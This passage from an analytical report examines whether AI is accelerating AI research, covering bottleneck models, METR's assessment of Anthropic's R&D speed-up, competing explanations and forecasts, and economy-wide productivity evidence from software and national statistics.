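The historical reply is the best of these, but the number of AI researchers was growing quickly over those ten years, which could have kept progress steady even if the shortage of large experiments was slowing it down. Davidson does not rule out a ceiling. He thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, largely because he and the researchers he has talked to find the lower ceilings implausible. With a thousand times today's labour, the formula gives a tenfold speed-up at 0.83 and a 32-fold speed-up at 1. Bottlenecks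 in this range would easily allow an initial burst of progress but matter much more later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance to a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective compute within a year, without new hardware.

### What eight times as much code implies

Substitution also matters within a researcher's own day. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated what this implies for uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output.

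Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If σ between coding and other work is 1, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. He then repeated the calculation for other values of σ:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
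| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Very different coding speed-ups fit the same eightfold rise because researchers change how they spend their time. If code is of little use without more of the other work, they spend less time coding, and AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive. If code can replace much of the other work, they code nearly all day, and a fourfold speed-up per hour is enough. These effects almost cancel out in the last column, partly by coincidence, because the cancellation is closest when code output rises about 7.4 times.

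Fixed proportions cannot produce the eightfold figure. A researcher who writes only as much code as her other work can use would at most double her code, however fast she became at coding. Kwa thinks that Anthropic's researchers still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. This is evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck inside a researcher's job, but not about whether researchers can do without chips.

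The calculation also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for the middle of that range and for AI helping less with the most important code. Researchers also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who objected to drawing so much from one metric, suggested that the true increase in useful code might be about 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5.

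AI progress depends on computation as well as labour, so even the higher figures do not mean that it has doubled in speed. Kwa sets labour's share at 0.55, following a suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt. With that share, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. With Ho and Whitfill's share of one third, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an eightfold uplift.

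### Training time and scale

The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement needed a new three-month run, a company could complete only four rounds a year, however many AI researchers it had. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a fixed interval between improvements rules out growth that would reach infinity in a finite time. But four rounds that each made software ten times as efficient would still make it 10,000 times as efficient within a year. Developers can also shorten the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training run, though nobody has shown how far this can go.

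Past progress may also have depended more on growth in computation than the usual estimates of *r* assume. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing well-known improvements from a small model, separately and together, and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that others in the literature would multiply that gain by less than ten, for a total of less than 100-fold.

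Most of the missing gain came from changes that help more as models grow. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, transformers needed about an eighth of the computation that LSTMs needed to reach an easy target, and a 29th to reach a harder one. Another change was a better rule for dividing extra computation between a larger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the figures for big models are extrapolations.

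The effect on *r* could be large. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14 doublings and a 100-fold gain is fewer than seven, so an *r* of 1.4 based on the first figure would fall below 0.65 if only the second were available. The drop would be smaller for a leading developer, because its fixed stock of chips would still be enormous. It could keep using everything that works at large scale, and would lose only the further gains that came as its models grew.

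Finding new methods of this kind would be harder. Josephson concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computation to discover and check. This weakens Davidson's hope of learning everything from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have ever more chips. Researchers with a fixed supply would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but we can't tell from past data how many such methods exist.

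### Work that is hard to score

Much of AI research has a clear score, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that this part is too narrow. Agents can already lower a model's error on a test, but that does not always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He writes that when developers refine a model after its main training run, over 90 percent of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

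If people still have to do 10 percent of the research and every project needs their part, progress can become at most ten times as fast. If their share falls to 1 percent, the limit rises to a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which better AI both gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. When the tasks are complementary, only the second effect raises the limit. The model deliberately leaves out experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion that automation had made possible.

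Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks these will be or how much they would slow the rest. A shortage of training data could also slow progress. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can make up for this by generating attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. In biology, they might have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. AI research is closer to coding in this respect, which favours a self-improvement loop.

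### More agents, more friction

Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI, but he calls the process lossy because he expects friction to increase with the number of agents, making progress closer to linear than exponential. Copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 400. Companies must also decide who gets their chips, and Lambert doubts that they would give billions of dollars' worth of computation to AI systems working alone.

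Some of this friction comes from human supervision, which full automation would remove. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same trouble finding enough useful tasks, and METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which agents soon ran out of easy improvements, supports him. However, estimates of *r* already account for ordinary duplication of effort through the λ in the growth equation. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times the progress. Lambert's argument counts against an *r* already above 1 only if friction gets worse as the workforce grows, so that λ falls.

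λ might well fall at the scale that forecasters have in mind. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, per day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in a run of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, if an AI as good as a human expert took no more computing power to run than today's models. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, but even the low end far exceeds the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. Economists have tested these growth equations mainly where research effort grew by a few percent a year, so nobody knows what λ would be for a workforce that suddenly became thousands of times larger. A smarter AI might avoid the problem by having ideas that extra copies of the same AI would not.

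### Experiments that would decide the matter

Ho and Whitfill, like Cunningham and colleagues, want a trial with randomly assigned research budgets. Such a trial is easier to run with AI agents, because an experimenter can control exactly how much they think and how many chips they use. *RSI Arena* (2026) shows that this usage can be tracked in practice. Ten agents did AI research on a shared cluster of 64 chips, and the platform counted every model call and every hour of chip time against the agent's budget.

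A randomised version could give some agents twice as many model calls, some twice the chip time, and others twice as much of both. If extra calls alone brought nearly as much progress as doubling both, a shortage of experiments would slow research only a little. If they brought almost none, σ would be low. The agents would need separate chips. In *RSI Arena* they shared the same queues, so a larger budget for one could slow down the others.

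Such a trial would measure substitution only for small models. Whitfill and Wu's contradictory estimates depend on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, so researchers would also have to test the agents' discoveries in training runs ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger. A company could automate much of its research without many more chips if the methods that did best in small runs also did best in large ones. If the ranking changed with size, the company would need large experiments to find out what works. Only a few companies have enough chips to run the largest of these tests.

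## What has been measured inside the AI companies

Nobody has run the trials that would show how much progress in AI speeds up further AI research, but the AI companies know how fast their own models have improved and how much of the work AI now does. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal records on this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the task, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI.

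METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

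### How fast Anthropic's models improved

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer. The published evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

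| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The 95 percent interval holds only if the main analysis is correct. Other analyses give estimates as low as 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing them could hide some of Anthropic's real gains.

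The scores of newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. They also do not fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with the pace unchanged before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern.

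### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

Unlike the 1.9, which is a measurement with known weaknesses, the 80 percent is the judgement of a few well-informed people, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,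 so full publication might not have settled the matter.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. It starts from Epoch AI's test for acceleration in public models, which is whether the trend in the best available scores on Epoch's index becomes steeper at some date. The slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, which coincided with the first reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

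When nostalgebraist separated the companies, the 2024 break appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

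This fits the public data well, and METR thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. Reasoning training less clearly explains why the pace was still high in October 2026, when Anthropic's employees were using much better agents. The evidence that persuaded METR on this point is redacted. Future scores could help decide between the two explanations, because a late switch to a better training method should steepen the line once, while AI researchers that keep improving should keep steepening it.

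### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated the uplift in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. AI speeds up only the algorithms, so they must improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
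2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms. That gives an uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at perhaps 10.

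The first step is easy to check. Suppose algorithms and computation each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from one unit to two and computation still contributes half a unit, algorithms have to contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the total, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much.

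The third step follows from the growth equation for software. Suppose research effort used to double every year, which was just enough to keep software improving at a steady rate. If the returns to research are 1, effort must quadruple every year to sustain twice that rate. Hiring and new chips supply one of the two doublings, and AI has to supply the other.

An uplift of ten means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day. Cotra compares this to a bubble in which time runs ten times as fast, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up through hiring, however many people it added. Ten researchers get in each other's way, and some work has to happen in sequence.

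However, the result is very sensitive to its inputs. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, and algorithms contribute half of progress, the first two steps give an uplift of only about 3. If labour's share in research is one third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, instead of one half, a threefold gain in algorithms would require an uplift of 27. Cotra describes the figure of ten as very uncertain, and it is best read as a consequence of METR's estimate under one simple model.

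### How much credit belongs to research computation

Cotra's second step assumes that the computation available for experiments grows no faster than it used to. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses the same model from Ryan Greenblatt as Kwa:

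software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour *K* times as productive and the company responds by also multiplying its research computation by *K*. Progress then speeds up by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, which equals *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55 percent of the gain and computation 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent covers both, AI's own contribution is 55 percent of 80 percent, or 44 percent of the acceleration, which is how Tadepalli gets AI's share below half.

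The model also changes how much uplift is needed. On Cotra's assumptions, a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress requires a ninefold gain in labour. If research computation rises in step with labour, a threefold gain in each is enough. Anthropic could then be progressing twice as fast even if its researchers were sped up far less than Cotra calculates.

Tadepalli's argument concerns the chips used for experiments, so METR's statement about training computation does not answer it. But the argument does depend on Anthropic having been able to get those chips. A company can't triple its research computation at will when chips are scarce and it also needs them to serve customers. If research computation had risen only by the square root of the gain in labour, AI's share would be about 57 percent. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent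 nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This leaves plenty of room for more experiments, but it doesn't establish that research computation grew faster after October 2025 than before, which it must have done to explain an acceleration.

How much of the speed-up to credit to AI also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought extra research chips because AI had made its researchers so productive, it would have had neither the chips nor the added productivity without AI. METR's figure is therefore reasonable for estimating what would have happened without AI. Tadepalli's split matters more for policy because, if it is right, a limit on research computation would slow the company considerably. It also matters for the prospect of a software intelligence explosion, because the more of last year's speed-up came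 from additional chips, the less it shows about what AI could do without them.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Cotra is somewhat more confident because Anthropic's employees, asked informally, say that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. Earlier METR research is a reason to treat this agreement with caution.

In early 2025, METR timed experienced open-source developers on their tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

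That result is a poor guide to present models. METR (2026) wrote in February that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that its new data were very weak evidence of how much. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could say reliably how long any one task had taken. Kwa adds that many developers had come to like working with AI so much that a proper trial was no longer possible.

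The trial is still a useful warning about self-reports, because the developers' estimate was too high by a factor of roughly 1.4. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their estimate of 12 would fall to between 8 and 9, which is still an enormous uplift. But there is no reason to expect the same error. Some of the developers in the trial were new to AI tools, unlike Anthropic's employees, and people may misjudge large speed-ups more than small ones.

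METR raised similar problems with a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its work AI does. Its code output per contributor was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, according to figures Kwa collected. Infobae reported in October 2026 that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*).

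The figures of 8 and 45 use different baselines and may count different people, so they are weak evidence for what would be an extraordinary jump in one quarter. The earlier series divides by everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, including people who rarely do. Kwa's simplest formula would convert a 45-fold rise in code into an uplift of 6.7. It assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old, which becomes harder to believe as people stop reading most of the code.

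A more direct measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their computation. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind this figure, so it may contain errors that a human judge would not make. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is close to doing all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on only a few months of data, and the last part of the work may be the hardest to hand over.

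These figures measure how much work AI does, and only indirectly how much faster the models improve. A company could give AI a quarter of its research and gain little if progress had not been limited by how much of that work people could do.

### When Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its work changed quickly during 2026. In April, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it said that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress and helped more with engineering than with research judgement. In its August risk report, it put the speed-up at less than twofold. In early November, it wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy, and on 10 November it stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold.

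METR also read a private version of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

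In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed by then. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the dispute was mainly about which side should get the benefit of the doubt.

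In its November statement, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold allows this because it covers expected as well as observed acceleration. The statement is therefore a forecast by people with very good information, and does not confirm METR's measurement.

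The threshold also leaves out the acceleration that comes from extra chips. Kwa calculates that if a company's computation rose eightfold over two years while the uplift reached about 3.5, its combined research input would be 5.1 times as large when it crossed the threshold. Some of that extra input would only make up for discoveries getting harder. Still, a threshold that counts only AI's contribution is a poor measure of how fast the models are improving overall.

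### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect and saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computation and more investment in the organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

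The difference between the two companies may be real. Anthropic's models were the best available for coding during much of this period, and it may have reorganised its research around them sooner. Or Google DeepMind may have accelerated earlier, as nostalgebraist thinks OpenAI did, in which case we would expect a straight line since then. The companies also use different indexes, and no outside group has reported comparing them on the same data.

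Google DeepMind's position soon changed. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He gave no figures and used the term in its mildest sense, for AI that helps to build its successors. AI could matter a great deal to a company's progress without speeding it up, if it replaced other gains that were running out. His remark is also weaker evidence than an index, though the index may not yet have included the gains he had in mind.

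### Longer tasks, and the trouble with measuring them

METR has also tested public models for the abilities that AI research requires. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour for the best model of March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

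This is very fast progress, but it isn't clear evidence that progress has sped up. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. The November figure is about 110 days. Taken at face value, the two estimates suggest that progress slowed slightly during the year in which Anthropic's progress is supposed to have doubled.

The comparison is unreliable because METR changed the tasks. In January, revising the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. A twenty-day difference between two sets of tasks could easily be an artefact of the change in tasks.

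The horizons and the index might also disagree for other reasons. Kinniment and colleagues tested models that anyone can use, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic included unreleased ones. The two scales need not move together, since nobody knows how many points on the index a doubling of the horizon is worth. Once models match the experts on most tasks, METR has to find longer tasks and pay people to spend days on them, which makes each new estimate more expensive and less certain. This measure did not clearly bend upwards in 2026, which counts against the claim that every measure of AI progress did.

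### How the evidence moved forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development a lot. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

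The group's main reason was the estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. In an update earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project had already brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that automates coding from late 2029.

METR's result surprised some forecasters much more than others. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thought people inside the companies had been saying much the same for some time. Even a rough estimate near 2 should change the minds of forecasters who expected 1.3.

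The new forecasts rest on METR's estimate, however, so they are not further evidence of acceleration. If the 1.9 turned out to be 1.4, or if most of the rise came from a delayed switch to reasoning training, much of the reason for the change in forecasts would disappear. The forecasts also combine a date for full automation with a view of what follows it, which Davidson (2026) separates in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects full automation considerably sooner, because AI is already much better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating.

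### What one year can reveal about a compounding loop

Suppose Anthropic's pace of progress doubled in October 2025 and has stayed constant since. In twelve months, the company would make two years of progress at the old rate. Now suppose the pace instead rose steadily over those twelve months, from the old rate to three times that rate. Total progress would be the same, but by the end of the year the company would be moving 50% faster than in the first case and still accelerating, as it would if self-improvement compounded. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the average, nobody could use the index alone to tell which case was true.

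Davidson examines the loop one link at a time. Better models have to supply more research labour, the labour has to produce more research overall, and the research has to produce better models. He thinks the year's evidence is strongest for the first link, because a moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in what AI could contribute.

On the link from labour to research, he argues that a doubled pace rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without faster growth in computation. This inference assumes that growth in computation for experiments did not speed up, which Tadepalli questions. A doubled pace is also compatible with the milder bottlenecks that Davidson already thought most likely. METR reported finding no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind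 that finding.

The evidence for the link from research to better models depends on what caused the speed-up. If AI labour caused most of it, much more work went into research, and each unit of work need not have become more productive. If AI labour caused little of it, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies, models improved faster without a matching rise in effort, so research must have become more productive. Davidson notes that anyone who accepts that the pace doubled has to raise their estimate of the strength of at least one link. The sceptical explanation of AI's role therefore removes some evidence for a loop but also adds a little.

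The self-reports allow a rough check on whether the loop has reached Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent per index point. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4 in a March 2026 survey and, informally, an uplift of about 12 in early November. At 15 percent per point, uplift would triple in about eight points. The loop was therefore above the threshold if the company's best internal models gained fewer than eight points between the two reports, and below it if they gained more. This assumes that staff exaggerated equally both times, and that a formal survey and informal remarks measure the same thing.

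All of this happened while Anthropic's computing power, staff and revenue were growing fast, so the pace could have doubled even if returns to research were below 1. Davidson thinks the self-improvement loop "could go either way".

Another year of data would be much more informative than the first. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic will make another two years' worth of progress by October 2027. If the pace keeps rising as in the example above, it will make four years' worth. METR could probably tell the difference, provided that Anthropic lets it measure again and that the benchmarks are still hard enough to distinguish one model from the next.

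## How fast AI changes the wider economy

American output per hour grew at close to its usual rate during the year in which METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. Defenders of the "normal technology" view expected this, because they think that people and organisations set the pace of economic change, whatever the models can do. But the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that AI is not yet good enough at most jobs to affect overall productivity much. The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to measure how much of the gain reaches customers in work that AI already does well.

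### Why adoption takes time

A capable AI can take years to change a workplace, for several reasons:

- Firms have to reorganise. Faster work on one task is worth little until the tasks before and after it change too. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, recall that computers raised productivity between the 1970s and 1990s only where firms also changed their workflows, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.
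- Dangerous work needs evidence of safety. A hospital or airline wants to know how often a system fails, and rare failures take a long time to count.
- Somebody has to be liable for mistakes. If a firm keeps a person to check and sign everything, that person's reading speed limits the output.
- Physical work needs equipment. An AI that knows how to lay bricks still needs a robot, and firms seldom replace machines that work.
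- Nobody has written down how to do many tasks. A dispatcher may know which customers will put up with a late delivery, but the company's records won't include this.

A better AI could learn what the dispatcher knows by interviewing them, but it couldn't decide who pays when it makes a mistake.

### From code to software that people use

Programmers adopted AI early, and they keep records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

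| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent rise in commits led to only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work still needed to review the code and launch the product. They estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and human effort. In the standard formula for combining two inputs of equal weight, that elasticity limits the gain at a single stage to 26 percent, however much code AI writes. AI could raise that limit by also taking over the later stages.

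In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, developers launched more new apps, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the additional apps are poor or people are slow to find them, and the data can't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, so it may miss much of the benefit. Developers chose when to adopt AI, which could exaggerate its measured effect, although tests with non-AI tools gave some reassurance.

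He and colleagues followed a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. Across 802 developers, output per person was nearly twice the old level in the tenth month. The announcement alone had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The researchers credit AI with about a 1.5-fold increase, less than the total rise, after comparing each developer's output before and after adoption and allowing for trends that affected everyone.

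The added pull requests were larger and contained more new features and bug fixes, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, so automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Old code barely benefited, possibly because the people who wrote it had not written down their reasons.

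This is strong evidence that AI can greatly raise the output of a willing company, but this one was an unusually favourable case. It put no limit on spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing at most twice as much value, perhaps because AI makes it easy to take on work that matters little.

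### What the national figures can attribute to AI

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which revised the 2.1 percent reported earlier in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent over the previous twelve years, but the improvement began before generative AI was in wide use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think that the improvement mostly has other causes and that AI's effect on productivity is still small.

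In the same release, productivity rose by 5.0 percent over the year at nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, the national accounts have no entry for AI, so economists have to infer its effect. In the paper's main model, AI raises productivity, but this result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

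A real effect of AI might be too small to see in productivity figures for the whole economy. Suppose programmers produce 2 percent of an economy's output and AI raises their output by 30 percent over two years. Total output would rise by 0.6 percent, or 0.3 percentage points a year, which is the size of the bureau's revision. The figures can therefore rule out a large transformation of the economy so far, but not a large change in one occupation.

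Building data centres affects the economy even if nobody uses them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building and equipping them has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but Furman assumes that about three quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to GDP. When he includes the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rise, his estimate of the total effect is about 0.6 percent.

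Furman can attribute this growth to the AI boom with some confidence, but the growth comes from spending in anticipation of AI's benefits. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains, and he calls the signs of those "debatable and not large". It also depends on the Federal Reserve's economic model, which Furman warns in *What If?* tends to produce small responses and can understate effects.

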